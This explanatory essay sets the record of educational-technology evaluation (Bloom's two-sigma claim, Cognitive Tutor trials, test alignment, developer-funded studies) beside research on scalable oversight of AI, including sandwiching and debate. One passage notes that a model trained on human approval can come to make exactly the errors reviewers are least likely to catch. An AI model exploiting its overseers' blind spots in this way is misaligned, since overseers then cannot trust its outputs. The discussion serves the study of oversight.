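# Evaluating AI when evaluators lack ground truth: the record of educational technology and the evidence for scalable oversight

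## What it means to evaluate without ground truth

Evaluating an AI system usually means comparing what it produced with a correct answer or a real outcome, which researchers call the ground truth. In some fields, evaluators cannot see the ground truth, or see it too late, and must rely on indirect signs. A school trying out an AI tutor, for example, must decide in June whether to pay for another year. It wants to know whether pupils learned more mathematics than they would have without the tutor, but it can see only how long they spent on it, whether they and their teachers like it, and how they scored on its own exercises.

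Many schools now face this decision. Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students, while New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). Accelerate is a US organisation that commissions independent evaluations of classroom AI tools, and its staff heard praise for the tools from schools in their studies. A student in East Palo Alto who was new to English spent free time using a language app instead of playing games. A teacher in Newark who began the year sceptical was convinced by the end. Accelerate did not count these stories as evidence of learning, since people can like a tool that teaches them nothing. Schools are buying AI tutors faster than researchers can establish what works, according to the National Student Support Accelerator's *Research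 on AI Tutoring*.

### Four kinds of missing ground truth

The difficulty of evaluating without ground truth depends on why the ground truth is missing. Sometimes it arrives late. For example, next year's exam will show what pupils can do without their tutoring software, but by then the school will have decided whether to renew the contract. The delay is a bigger problem for the school than for researchers, who can record a claim now and check it a year later.

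Sometimes the truth can be found, but finding it takes more time or expertise than evaluators have. A good teacher could find out what each pupil understands by sitting with them for an hour, but no school has the time. Evaluating software poses the same difficulty. People now describe a program in everyday language and let a model write all of it, but many of them lack the expertise to review a large body of code, as *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) points out. Evaluators in this position usually check a sample and hope that it is typical.

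In most laboratory studies of AI oversight, the researchers know the correct answer but withhold it from the judge, the person or weaker model that must decide whether a stronger system is right. The judge works without ground truth, but the researchers still use it to score the results.

For some questions, nobody has the answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether a very advanced AI system would act against its developers' intentions where it could do serious harm. Nobody can safely put the system in that position to find out. Researchers instead run honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much the results reveal about the advanced system. In most fields, the paper argues, later experiments and real-world failures correct early mistakes, but here the failure itself could be catastrophic.

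One decision can lack ground truth in several of these ways. The school will get its examination results later, but it will never learn what results the same pupils would have had without the tutor.

### Proxies and counterfactuals

Time on the tutor, satisfaction and exercise scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the outcome of interest. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish a criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, which one can measure directly, from a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which one can measure only through proxies. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs, so a poor proxy can still support a modest claim. For example, high scores on the tutor's exercises are decent evidence that pupils can do those exercises with the tutor open,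 but much weaker evidence that they can do algebra.

Teachers faced this problem before there were AI tutors. In an interview for Tes' *The fact is, teaching is just a difficult thing to judge*, the education researcher Robert Coe says that what an observer can see in a lesson is a weak proxy for learning. A lesson can show all the good signs while pupils practise things they could already do, which suits both pupils and teachers because it is not too taxing. Even a test score may mislead. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Just because they're engaged, it doesn't mean they're learning* cites a distinction the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork made in 2015 between performance, what a pupil can do now, and learning, what the pupil can still do next month.

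Even with a better test, the school would still need to compare each pupil's score with the score that pupil would have had without the tutor. No method can recover this counterfactual score for an individual pupil. Researchers can estimate the average counterfactual score for a group from other pupils who did not have the tutor, but the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are alike.

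A randomised trial assigns pupils, classes or schools to the tutor by chance, which tends to balance the groups on every trait, including those nobody recorded. A quasi-experiment compares groups that formed in some other way, for instance because teachers referred certain pupils, and adjusts for known differences such as earlier test scores. It cannot adjust for differences nobody measured, so if keener pupils chose the tutor, some of the effect of their keenness will be attributed to the tutor. For this reason, the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's service for vetting education research, never gives a quasi-experiment its top rating.

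Randomisation can also fail if pupils drop out, or if parents who hear about the tutoring move their children into the classes that have it, because the groups are then no longer alike. The cheapest and worst method is to test a school's pupils in September and again in June and credit the tutor with the gain. The Clearinghouse refuses to review such studies, since nobody can separate the tutor's effect from the effects of ordinary teaching and being a year older.

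The Clearinghouse also rejects a test as "overaligned" if it gives one group an unfair advantage. A test made of the tutor's own exercises would probably be overaligned, because only one group has practised on them.

### How large is an effect?

Schools use different tests with different scales, so a gain of five points means little by itself. Researchers therefore divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is the effect size. The Clearinghouse uses a version called Hedges' *g*:

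$$g = \omega \times \frac{\bar{y}_T - \bar{y}_C}{SD_p}, \qquad SD_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_T-1)\,SD_T^2 + (n_C-1)\,SD_C^2}{n_T+n_C-2}}$$

Here $\bar{y}_T$ and $\bar{y}_C$ are the average scores of the treated and comparison groups, $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of pupils in each, and $SD_p$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. The factor $\omega = 1 - 3/(4(n_T+n_C-2)-1)$ corrects a slight upward bias in small samples and is nearly 1 in large ones.

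The Clearinghouse's handbook works through a reading trial. The 39 treated pupils average 59.12 points with an SD of 12.32, and the 41 comparison pupils average 54.34 with an SD of 11.57. The difference is 4.78 points, the pooled SD is 11.94 and $\omega$ is 0.99, so

$$g = 0.99 \times \frac{4.78}{11.94} = 0.40.$$

An effect size converts into something easier to picture if scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Take the median pupil of the comparison group, who scores better than half of that group, and raise the pupil's score by *g* standard deviations. With an effect of 0.40 the pupil reaches the 66th percentile, ahead of 66 per cent of the comparison group. The What Works Clearinghouse calls the gain of 16 percentile points the improvement index. The same calculation for three other effect sizes gives:

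| Effect size | Percentile the median pupil would reach |
|---|---|
| 0.06 SD | about the 52nd |
| 0.2 SD | about the 58th |
| 2 SD | about the 98th |

In a year group of 100, an effect of 0.06 would move the middle pupil up about two places, and an effect of 2 would move that pupil nearly to the top.

The first of two cautions about these numbers is that a measured effect can arise by chance. In the reading trial, the standard error, which expresses the uncertainty of the estimate, is 0.22. This gives a rough 95 per cent range from just below zero to about 0.83, so eighty pupils are too few to rule out that the programme had no effect. By the same formula, a simple trial with no adjustment for earlier scores would need more than 4,000 pupils for the range around a measured effect of 0.06 to exclude zero.

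The other caution is that dividing by the spread of class or school averages makes an effect look bigger, because those averages vary much less than individual pupils' scores. In another of the handbook's examples, a difference of 2.56 points, with a spread of 3.64 between group averages, would give an effect size of about 0.67. Converted to the scale of individual pupils, the same result is 0.36.

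### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

AI developers face a problem similar to the school's. They train models partly on human judgements. People mark which answers are good, and training makes similar answers more likely. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that still work when people can't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

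Most proposals use AI to help the judge. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares this with consultancy, where a single system argues for one answer. To find out whether any such method helps, researchers need to measure how often the judge is right, which requires questions with known answers.

The standard design is called sandwiching, after a 2021 proposal by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than ordinary people and worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or from anything experts have written. Cotra's example was a group with no clinicians and no medical literature trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The experts score the result at the end.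 Researchers can then compare how the model performs under non-expert and expert supervision, and some report the share of such a gap that a method closes.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used an answer key instead of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions. Some came from specialised examinations, and others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to read. They could question a chat assistant that often made mistakes. Participants using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

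The researchers excluded one of the five participants on each task. These two participants had scored far higher unaided than their colleagues (84 per cent against 57 on the examination questions, 89 against 49 on the stories) and higher than the model. Keeping them would have broken the design, which needs a judge who knows less than the system. The exclusion is defensible, and it shows how much work it takes to set up an experiment with such a judge. The answer key mattered just as much, because without it the researchers could not have told whether the assistant's confident answers had informed people or misled them.

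Scalable oversight is meant eventually to work without an answer key. Bowman and colleagues want methods that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, without an expert to check the result. An experiment with a hidden answer key is therefore a proxy for a situation where no key exists, and the claim that its results carry over rests on argument. Bowkis and colleagues suggest bringing the proxy closer to that situation by using judgements that are easy for specialists but hard for everyone else, or research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. People have already found the answers in both cases, so these questions may be easier than the ones that worry the researchers most.

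### Who adapts

Proxies also come to measure something different once people or systems respond to them. A pupil may discover that the tutor will supply the next step and stop working it out, while the exercise scores keep rising. An evaluator who believes that a system knows more than they do is more likely to defer to it when it is wrong, a risk that *Confirmation bias* (2025) raises for oversight methods. The evaluated system can also adapt, even without any intention to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

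### Why education has a record worth studying

In education, the truth is usually slow or expensive to establish, but it tends to emerge. Pupils sit examinations that neither the seller of a product nor its evaluator wrote, and years after a striking claim someone can run a larger trial of the same idea. Governments have also paid for the checking. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 directed American schools to look for "scientifically based research", and the Department of Education founded the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002 to help them find it. So many claims about teaching and technology, some dating from the 1980s, have both an original result and a later one from a stricter test. Research on scalable oversight is too young to have many such pairs. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown debate or its rivals to work in practice.

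The evidence on generative AI in education is also recent, whereas the older claims have been retested for decades. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review published in March, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence. None measured effects on students in American schools, and much of the research took place in constrained conditions, such as a single 20-minute session. By November, the updated review (AI Hub for Education, 2026) counted 52 papers, including five new studies of student-facing tools in American schools.

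## Bloom's two-sigma tutoring claim and the trials that followed

In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, claimed that one-to-one tutoring could raise pupils' achievement by two standard deviations (sigmas), enough to take an average pupil to the 98th percentile. Schools could not afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom asked researchers to find cheaper methods that worked nearly as well.

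The evidence came almost entirely from two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs at the University of Texas, read both dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* and was surprised to find a lot to like. In small experiments lasting three weeks, Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils in grades 4, 5 and 8 to ordinary whole-class teaching, mastery learning or tutoring. A conventional class had one teacher and 25 to 30 pupils, according to Lumen Learning's *In Pursuit of the Holy Grail*, while tutors taught one to three pupils at a time. The tutored pupils outscored the whole-class pupils by an average of two standard deviations.

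### What the tutored pupils received

Besides a tutor, the tutored pupils had retests, which the whole-class pupils did not. Everyone took a quiz at the end of each unit, but a tutored pupil who scored below 80 per cent in Anania's study, or 90 per cent in Burke's, reviewed the missed ideas and took a second quiz with new questions. Those who fell short again got more help and another quiz. By Burke's account, the whole-class pupils also had about an hour less instruction a week. Bloom acknowledged the extra quizzes but wrote that tutored pupils needed very little corrective work. That is inconsistent with Anania's figures, which show her tutored pupils scoring 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the original quiz in week one, 20 points higher in week two and 30 in week three.

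The tutors also had training that the other teachers lacked, for example in giving feedback and asking leading questions. Their sessions replaced ordinary lessons, whereas many school programmes add tutoring to them.

The mastery-learning group had the quizzes and corrections without a tutor, so its results show roughly what those contributed. Von Hippel estimates that these pupils finished 1.1 SD ahead of the whole-class group, which leaves 0.9 SD for the tutors. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, put the split at 1.2 and 0.8. On either estimate, the tutors account for less than half of the two-sigma effect. Neither student tested tutoring without the mastery procedure, so the effect of tutoring alone is unknown.

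Anania and Burke taught probability to the younger pupils and cartography to the eighth-graders because the subjects were new to them, and tested them on what they had just covered. This is a normal way to study learning, but it favours large effects, since pupils who start from nothing can pull far ahead in three weeks. Three weeks of any teaching will raise scores much less on a mathematics examination, which draws on years of accumulated knowledge.

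Bloom knew of a lower estimate. He said he had adapted his table of teaching methods from one by Herb Walberg, who put the effect of tutoring at 0.40 standard deviations (SDs). Bloom kept that number but relabelled it as the effect of "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring", and put his students' estimate of 2.00 at the top of the list. Two years earlier, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik had reviewed 65 tutoring studies, only one of which reported an effect of two SDs. Von Hippel gives the average effect in that review as 0.33, and Kulik and Fletcher give it as 0.40, so it was at most a fifth of Bloom's figure.

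### Human tutors and tutoring software

Researchers nevertheless came to believe that simple teaching programs raised scores by about 0.3 SD, more sophisticated tutoring software by 1 and human tutors by 2. The computer scientist Kurt VanLehn checked these figures in a 2011 review. In slides for a later talk, VanLehn (2012) explained that many people believed tutoring worked better the more often tutor and pupil interacted. With an answer-based program, the pupil solves a problem on paper, types in the answer and gets feedback. A step-based program responds to each line of working, and a substep-based one also asks about the reasoning behind each line.

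VanLehn's average effect sizes, as reproduced in the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, were 0.31 for answer-based programs, 0.76 for step-based programs and 0.79 for human tutors. Step-based programs nearly matched human tutors, largely because human tutors were much less effective than Bloom had claimed. The human figure came from ten studies, including Anania's, which was part of Bloom's original evidence. Kulik and Fletcher report that the median drops to 0.68 without her study.

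Kulik and Fletcher then collected 50 controlled evaluations of tutoring software that helps pupils during a problem as well as after it. Pupils who used the software did better in 46 of them, and the median effect was 0.66. The result depended heavily on who had written the test:

| Test used | Studies | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Locally developed | 38 | 0.73 |
| Both kinds | 3 | 0.45 |
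| Standardised | 9 | 0.13 |

Kulik and Fletcher had already excluded studies whose tests reused the software's own exercises, so pupils having seen the questions can't fully explain the gap. But we can't conclude from the table that the type of test caused it, because most of the studies with standardised tests were large evaluations of one product, Cognitive Tutor, in school mathematics.

Better evidence comes from studies that used both local and standardised tests to evaluate the same software and teaching. An early version of Cognitive Tutor, which three Pittsburgh high schools used in 1993–94, had an effect of 0.99 on local problem-solving tests and 0.36 on standardised ones. In two later studies of pre-algebra classes, the effects were 0.71 on local tests and 0.18 on standardised ones in the first, and 0.28 and 0.13 in the second.

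Kulik and Fletcher argue that the software taught the problem-solving it was designed to teach and did not harm the skills that multiple-choice tests emphasise. That is a fair defence if a school wants problem-solving and trusts the local test to measure it, but a school that wants better results on a state examination should expect an effect size nearer 0.13.

### RAND's trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I

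In 2001 Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University claimed that programs such as Cognitive Tutor were "solving the two sigma problem". The research organisation RAND later put the algebra course through a much harder test, described in *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Pane and Sales, 2018). The trial covered 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states. Researchers matched similar schools, then randomly assigned them to Cognitive Tutor Algebra I or their existing algebra curriculum. Each school took part for two years, with a new set of pupils in the second.

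The treatment was a whole course. Pupils spent three days a week in lessons built on the publisher's materials and two on the software, and teachers had four days of training, according to the What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026). Otherwise schools got "no special support", Education Week (2013) reported, because the researchers wanted to know what would happen in ordinary use. The outcome was a commercial algebra examination from CTB/McGraw-Hill, an independent measure. *The Role of Mastery Learning in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2017) gives the effects in SDs, with 95 per cent ranges:

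| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | −0.10 ± 0.2 | 0.22 ± 0.2 |
| Middle schools | −0.03 ± 0.2 | 0.19 ± 0.3 |

Only the second-year result in high schools has an interval that excludes zero, and the margin is small. The effect of 0.22 standard deviations is about a tenth of Bloom's figure. In May 2026 the What Works Clearinghouse reviewed the results for grades 8 to 12 together and found no statistically significant effect in either year. That review gave the trial's design the Clearinghouse's top rating. Five months earlier, another Clearinghouse review had failed the study because the groups being compared were not shown to be equivalent.

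The usual explanation for the better results in the second year is that schools needed a year to adapt. Teachers could have adapted, but pupils could not, because all but a few who repeated algebra were new each year. In a 1993 geometry study that Kulik and Fletcher describe, tutoring software raised scores by 0.96 SD with a teacher who had used such programs before and lowered them by 0.23 SD with two who had not. While the class worked at the computers, the experienced teacher walked around helping pupils who were stuck and giving others harder questions, whereas the other two marked papers. With only three teachers, though, the difference in scores may have had more to do with other differences between them than with their experience.

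Israni and colleagues used software logs from 18 of the high schools to check whether RAND's teachers had learned to run the course as its designers intended. They found nearly the opposite. The median pupil's time on the software fell from 33 hours in the first year to 24 in the second, and the number of problems solved fell from 309 to 228. Schools in Texas, Michigan and Kentucky switched many pupils to customised sequences of topics. Teachers were also about twice as likely to move pupils on before they had mastered a section, although this still happened in only 2 per cent of sections.

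So if teachers adapted, they did it by departing from the design. Israni and colleagues suggest that schools may have learned which pupils needed the software most, or that teachers may have steered pupils towards topics likely to come up in state tests. In the second year, more pupils worked on equations with variables on both sides than on any of the six preceding units. If those topics also featured in the trial's algebra examination, some of the gain would reflect a closer match between course and test. Moving pupils on early is a less likely cause of the improvement because it probably lowered scores, though that estimate is quasi-experimental.

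New releases of the software also came out during the trial, and they may have changed its effect. The effect of a physics tutor at the US Naval Academy rose from 0.21 in its first year to 0.57 afterwards, when its developers had fixed bugs and added problems. Chance may also have played a part. The two high-school estimates differ by 0.32 SD, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.04 to 0.60 if they are treated as independent. For middle schools the range includes zero. Teacher experience is still a plausible explanation, but experience, pupils, software and curriculum all changed in the same year. A trial that compared new and experienced teachers at the same time could separate the effect of experience from the others.

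### Tutoring at scale

Estimates of human tutoring's effect have also fallen as programmes have grown. A 2020 review of randomised trials found an average effect of 0.37 SD, and von Hippel notes that none of its 96 studies reached two sigma. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) pooled 265 randomised trials to estimate how much of such an effect would remain in the programmes American schools were setting up after the pandemic. When they narrowed the sample towards large American programmes judged by standardised tests, the effect fell to between a third and a half of its size in the full sample, mainly because it shrank steeply as programmes got bigger. After one disappointing evaluation, Kraft told The Hechinger Report that he and other researchers needed to "recalibrate" their expectations.

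Two tutoring programmes in Chicago show how much delivery can matter. Between 2008 and 2012, Chicago and three other large districts paid private firms $1,100 to $2,000 per eligible pupil for tutoring. Pupils got about half an hour a week on average, often in groups, and attendance was patchy. Only Chicago had a measurable gain, of 0.06 SD. Some of the city's high schools later brought in Saga Education, whose tutors had 100 hours of training and saw two pupils at a time for 45 minutes a day. This programme cost $3,500 to $4,300 per pupil and raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD. Kraft and colleagues likewise found that programmes with a package of recommended design features avoided part of the decline.

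### How the figure survived

People continued to cite Bloom's two-sigma figure despite all this. Hess recalls in *Academics and the People Who Don't Read Them* that the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg organisation set themselves the goal of "at least a two standard deviation improvement" in mathematical proficiency. Sal Khan titled a 2023 talk promoting Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, "The Two Sigma Solution". In 2024, the technology investor Marc Andreessen told podcast listeners that one-on-one tutoring "reliably" produced two-sigma gains. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also invoked Bloom's result, according to Mathchops' *A Lesson For AI Tutors*. In June 2025, a writer on AI tutoring at Glite (2025) described being shocked to discover the study's flaws after basing a view of the whole field on it.

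When Hess wrote about von Hippel's critique, several academics complained that everyone already knew the better research. Hess replied that school leaders and investors had mostly picked up the two-sigma figure at conferences and from vendors, and had never read any of that research.

Bloom has a reasonable defence. The essay's subtitle describes a search for "methods of group instruction as effective as one-to-one tutoring", and VanderVeen (2014), in *Personalization and the 2 Sigma Problem*, reads it as a challenge to researchers. On that reading, the experiments show what pupils can do under intensive conditions and were never meant to predict results in ordinary schools. Von Hippel accepts that the effects were real. Software has since exceeded two standard deviations. Kulik and Fletcher include two evaluations of a program that trained US Navy technicians, with effects of 1.97 and 3.18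 SD on written and oral examinations, although the sailors who used it had spent less than half as long on their course as the comparison group. Those trials had only 40 and 24 participants, and the program filled whole weeks of full courses.

The defence justifies Bloom's ambition, but not his attributing the whole effect to tutoring. The effect came from tutoring, retesting, extra time and tutor training together, and Bloom listed it beside averages for other methods as if the numbers were comparable. Readers who took it for the normal effect of a tutor were reading the table as he had presented it.

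### How much was the treatment and how much the test

Two changes roughly account for the fall from Bloom's 2.0 to the 0.27 that Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found for human tutoring on standardised tests. Removing the quizzes and corrections lowers the effect from 2.0 to 0.9, close to the 0.84 that the same review found on narrow tests written by the researchers. Replacing those tests with standardised ones lowers it to 0.27. By this estimate, the change in treatment accounts for nearly two thirds of the fall and the change in test for about a third.

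However, the share of the drop due to each change depends on which comes first. A 1990 review of mastery learning found an effect of 0.57 on local tests and 0.29 on standardised ones. If both parts of Bloom's effect shrank in the proportions these reviews found, switching to a standardised test alone would cut the effect from 2.0 to about 0.85. Removing the quizzes and corrections would then cut it by about another 0.6, so the change of test would account for two thirds of the total drop. Repeating Anania's and Burke's experiments with both kinds of test could settle the matter, but nobody has replicated them.

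The early Cognitive Tutor study provides a cleaner comparison for software because only the test differed. Changing the test cut the effect by nearly two thirds, from 0.99 to 0.36. The further decline in large tutoring programmes has more to do with the treatment. Kraft and colleagues attribute it mainly to scale, and in Chicago the pupils who gained least received half an hour of tutoring a week.

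## How test choice, study size and sponsorship change measured effects

Bloom's figure fell as later researchers changed the treatment, the test and the scale of the programme. Similar choices affect results throughout education research. In 2016 Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin compared 645 evaluations of reading, mathematics and science programmes. According to the summary in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, average effects were about twice as large in published articles as in unpublished reports, in small trials as in large ones, and on tests made by the experimenters as on independent measures. Quasi-experiments also gave larger effects than randomised trials.

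Published articles probably show larger effects because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. The other differences are harder to interpret because part of the larger effect may be real.

### Programmes that schools choose for themselves

The later article *Lessons Learned From Large-Scale Randomized Experiments* (Slavin and Cheung, 2017) reports effects more than 1.4 times as large in quasi-experiments as in randomised ones. Slavin and Cheung suggest that better teachers may be more willing and able to take up a new programme, an advantage that is hard to measure. Randomly assigning pupils within a school doesn't solve the problem if the teachers volunteered.

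The error may be small where researchers have good records. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research* (2026), cite a comparison of 14 English primary-school programmes evaluated both ways. The quasi-experiments were typically off by 0.03 SD. A similar comparison of four programmes found an error of 0.01 SD. Sims and colleagues conclude that quasi-experiments will often be the better guide to programmes already widely used, because they cost less and can include far more pupils.

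That argument is good when effects are large. It is weaker when a typical effect is 0.06 SD, the average in the large trials described below, because an error of 0.03 SD is then half the effect. The finding also applies only to choices that schools make. Sims and colleagues note that pupils' own choices are considerably harder to adjust for, and pupils often decide for themselves whether to use an AI tutor.

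Quasi-experiments do not inflate effects everywhere. *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies* (2020) reports similar effects from quasi-experiments and randomised trials. In *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) write that quasi-experimental effects in poorer countries are generally smaller than those from randomised trials. They cite a suggestion that better and richer programmes there tend to get more rigorous evaluations.

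### Why small studies find larger effects

Kraft (2020) collected 1,942 effect sizes from 747 randomised trials that used standardised achievement tests. The median effect falls steeply with the number of pupils:

| Pupils in the study | Median effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 0.24 |
| 101–250 | 0.12 |
| 251–500 | 0.15 |
| 501–2,000 | 0.09 |
| More than 2,000 | 0.03 |

All these studies were randomised, so schools' choices can't explain the pattern. Chance explains some of it, because results from small trials vary widely, and if researchers don't publish the low ones, the average of the rest is too high. Researchers testing an idea for the first time also tend to recruit the pupils they expect to benefit most. Such pupils are often similar to one another, which reduces the standard deviation and so increases the effect size. Researchers working with four classrooms can also give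 each teacher a level of help that would be impossible with four hundred.

Neitzel and colleagues examined the What Works Clearinghouse's reading and mathematics studies to find out why smaller studies had larger effects. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for research design, type of programme and type of test. According to the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's summary, they considered selective publication, stronger programmes, weaker methods and unusually careful delivery as explanations, and concluded that even together these did not account for the whole difference.

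It matters to a school which explanation is right, because careful delivery produces real learning that the school might reproduce by taking the same care. Selective publication and a narrow spread of scores increase the measured effect without any extra learning.

Measured effects also vary with study size and design together. In the 645 studies, large randomised trials averaged an effect of 0.12 SD and small quasi-experiments 0.32 SD. Slavin and Cheung therefore advise comparing a result only with others from similar studies. They consider an effect of 0.20 SD impressive in a large randomised trial but modest in a small quasi-experiment.

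### What the test covers

Suppose a programme raises pupils' chance of answering correctly by 20 percentage points on every item it has taught, and by nothing on the others. Researchers give pupils a 40-item test on which scores have a standard deviation of 8 items. If the test has *k* taught items, the effect size is

$$d = \frac{0.20 \times k}{8}.$$

With 30 taught items, the average pupil gets six more right and the effect is 0.75 SD. With 5 taught items, the pupil gets one more right and the effect is 0.125. On the first test the programme would move the median pupil to about the 77th percentile, and on the second to about the 55th, although the pupils have learned exactly the same things. (In practice the standard deviation would probably change a little with the items, which the example ignores.)

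Only the second test is a useful guide to results on a wider syllabus, though neither is wrong. Similarly, in experiments on AI oversight, a method that helps judges with only one kind of question will look better the more questions of that kind the researchers include.

In *Making Sense of Effect Sizes* (2023), Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin compared effects measured by tests that a programme's developer or the study's own researchers had made with effects measured by independent tests. They used 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, according to EdCentral, a website that summarised the work. Within the same study, effects were 0.24 to 0.32 SD larger on the tests made by developers or researchers. In these comparisons, as in the early Cognitive Tutor study, the programme was the same and only the test differed.

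Wolf and Harbatkin also found that differences in study quality, delivery and the pupils involved did not explain the gap. They concluded that the two kinds of test measure abilities that overlap very little. If so, a large gain on a developer's test is little reason to expect a gain on the state examination.

Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, looked for the cause in individual test items. They analysed 54 effects from 32 randomised trials, calculating the effect on each item and how widely these effects varied within a test. Item effects varied about twice as much on researchers' own tests as on independent ones. On one vocabulary test, the average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect on the word "settle" exceeded 3 SD, even though the programme had reportedly not taught that word directly.

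A few items like that can raise a whole test's average. But when Gilbert and Soland adjusted for variation between items, the gap between effects on researchers' tests and on independent ones fell only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD. In an earlier version of their paper, based on 45 effects from 30 studies, it fell from 0.24 to 0.15. An estimate that changes so much between versions is not very reliable. Most of the comparisons are also between different studies, which may differ in more than their tests.

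Variation between items reveals only uneven alignment between programme and test, so the small reduction doesn't show that alignment is unimportant. If the programme in the example had taught all 40 items, every item would show the same gain, with no variation to adjust for, and the effect would be a full standard deviation.

Sims and colleagues defend closely aligned tests for research that aims to test a theory. They describe an experiment in which undergraduates learned to explain each step of a mathematical proof to themselves, then took a researcher-written comprehension test. The trained students scored 0.95 SD higher. A test of proof comprehension was the right choice because the question was whether self-explanation helps people understand proofs. A broad mathematics examination would mostly have measured other things. The theory predicts only that the trained students will do better,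 so the size of the effect hardly matters.

The choice of test matters a great deal to someone choosing between programmes. Sims and colleagues give the example of a trial in 54 mathematics classes, where pupils who practised several kinds of problem mixed together outscored those who practised one kind at a time by 0.83 SD. The researchers' test covered exactly the content of their worksheets, so the figure can't be compared with results from broad examinations. Even so, Sims and colleagues want more tests aligned with what a programme teaches, because they think broad tests rarely give precise enough results to compare programmes. They cite the Nuffield Early Language Intervention, an English programme whose trials used aligned tests and which is one of only two from its funder to have shown consistent benefits. Aligned tests could have produced that consistency either by detecting real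 effects that broad tests miss or by exaggerating the effects, and the example does little to show which.

### Who pays for the evaluation

Companies often evaluate the programmes they sell. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations conducted or funded by a programme's developer with independent ones. All came from the What Works Clearinghouse and had passed its checks. For the same programme, developers' studies reported effects 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies. According to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, an early draft used 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones, and 18 programmes had studies of both kinds.

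The comparison within programmes largely rules out the explanation that developers pay for evaluations of programmes that work. But schools may have delivered the programme better when a developer paid for the study. A developer's staff know the product, and may train teachers more thoroughly or notice sooner when a class is using it badly. They may also pick schools where they expect it to do well. In either case pupils could really have learned more, and the result would be accurate for those schools but misleading for others.

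A less innocent explanation is that developers are more likely than independent researchers to bury disappointing results, and Wolf and colleagues found some evidence of this. Rebecca Wolf told The Hechinger Report that an independent researcher usually has to report to a government or foundation whatever happens, whereas a company can call a failed trial a pilot and file it away. Wolf also came across a developer study that had dropped some pupils from the treatment group after randomisation. If those pupils were struggling, and similar pupils stayed in the comparison group, the programme would look better than it was. Developers also often write their own tests, which adds the alignment problem.

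The 1.7 is an average, so nobody can use it to correct a particular company's claim. It is also hard for a school to know when to be suspicious, because studies did not always disclose developer funding, and Wolf often had to contact the researchers to find out.

### What large independent trials find

Two public funders, the Education Endowment Foundation in England and the National Center for Education Evaluation in the United States, commission trials that avoid most of these problems. Independent evaluators assign schools or pupils at random, choose tests that do not unduly favour the programme, register their analysis in advance and publish whatever they find. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) collected 141 of these trials, covering 1.2 million pupils, in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*. The mean effect was 0.06 SD, and about two thirds of the effects were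 positive, but only 23 per cent were significantly above zero and 3 per cent were significantly below it.

The funders had thought all of these programmes promising, but many of the trials were too imprecise to show whether the programmes worked. The average 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide, so a trial with an average result and an average interval would have a range from −0.09 to 0.21 SD. That range runs from slight harm to nearly as much as American pupils gain in reading between fifth and sixth grade, which is about 0.23 SD. Such a result would give a school no good reason either to buy the programme or to drop it.

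Most of these trials had more than 2,000 pupils but were still imprecise, mainly because researchers usually have to assign whole schools or classes. Pupils in the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so their scores tend to be similar, and each extra pupil from that school adds little information. Slavin and Cheung estimate that 200 to 300 pupils can be enough to detect an effect of 0.20 if researchers assign them individually and have good earlier scores. If researchers assign classes or schools, they typically need 40 to 50 of them, or 1,200 to more than 10,000 pupils.

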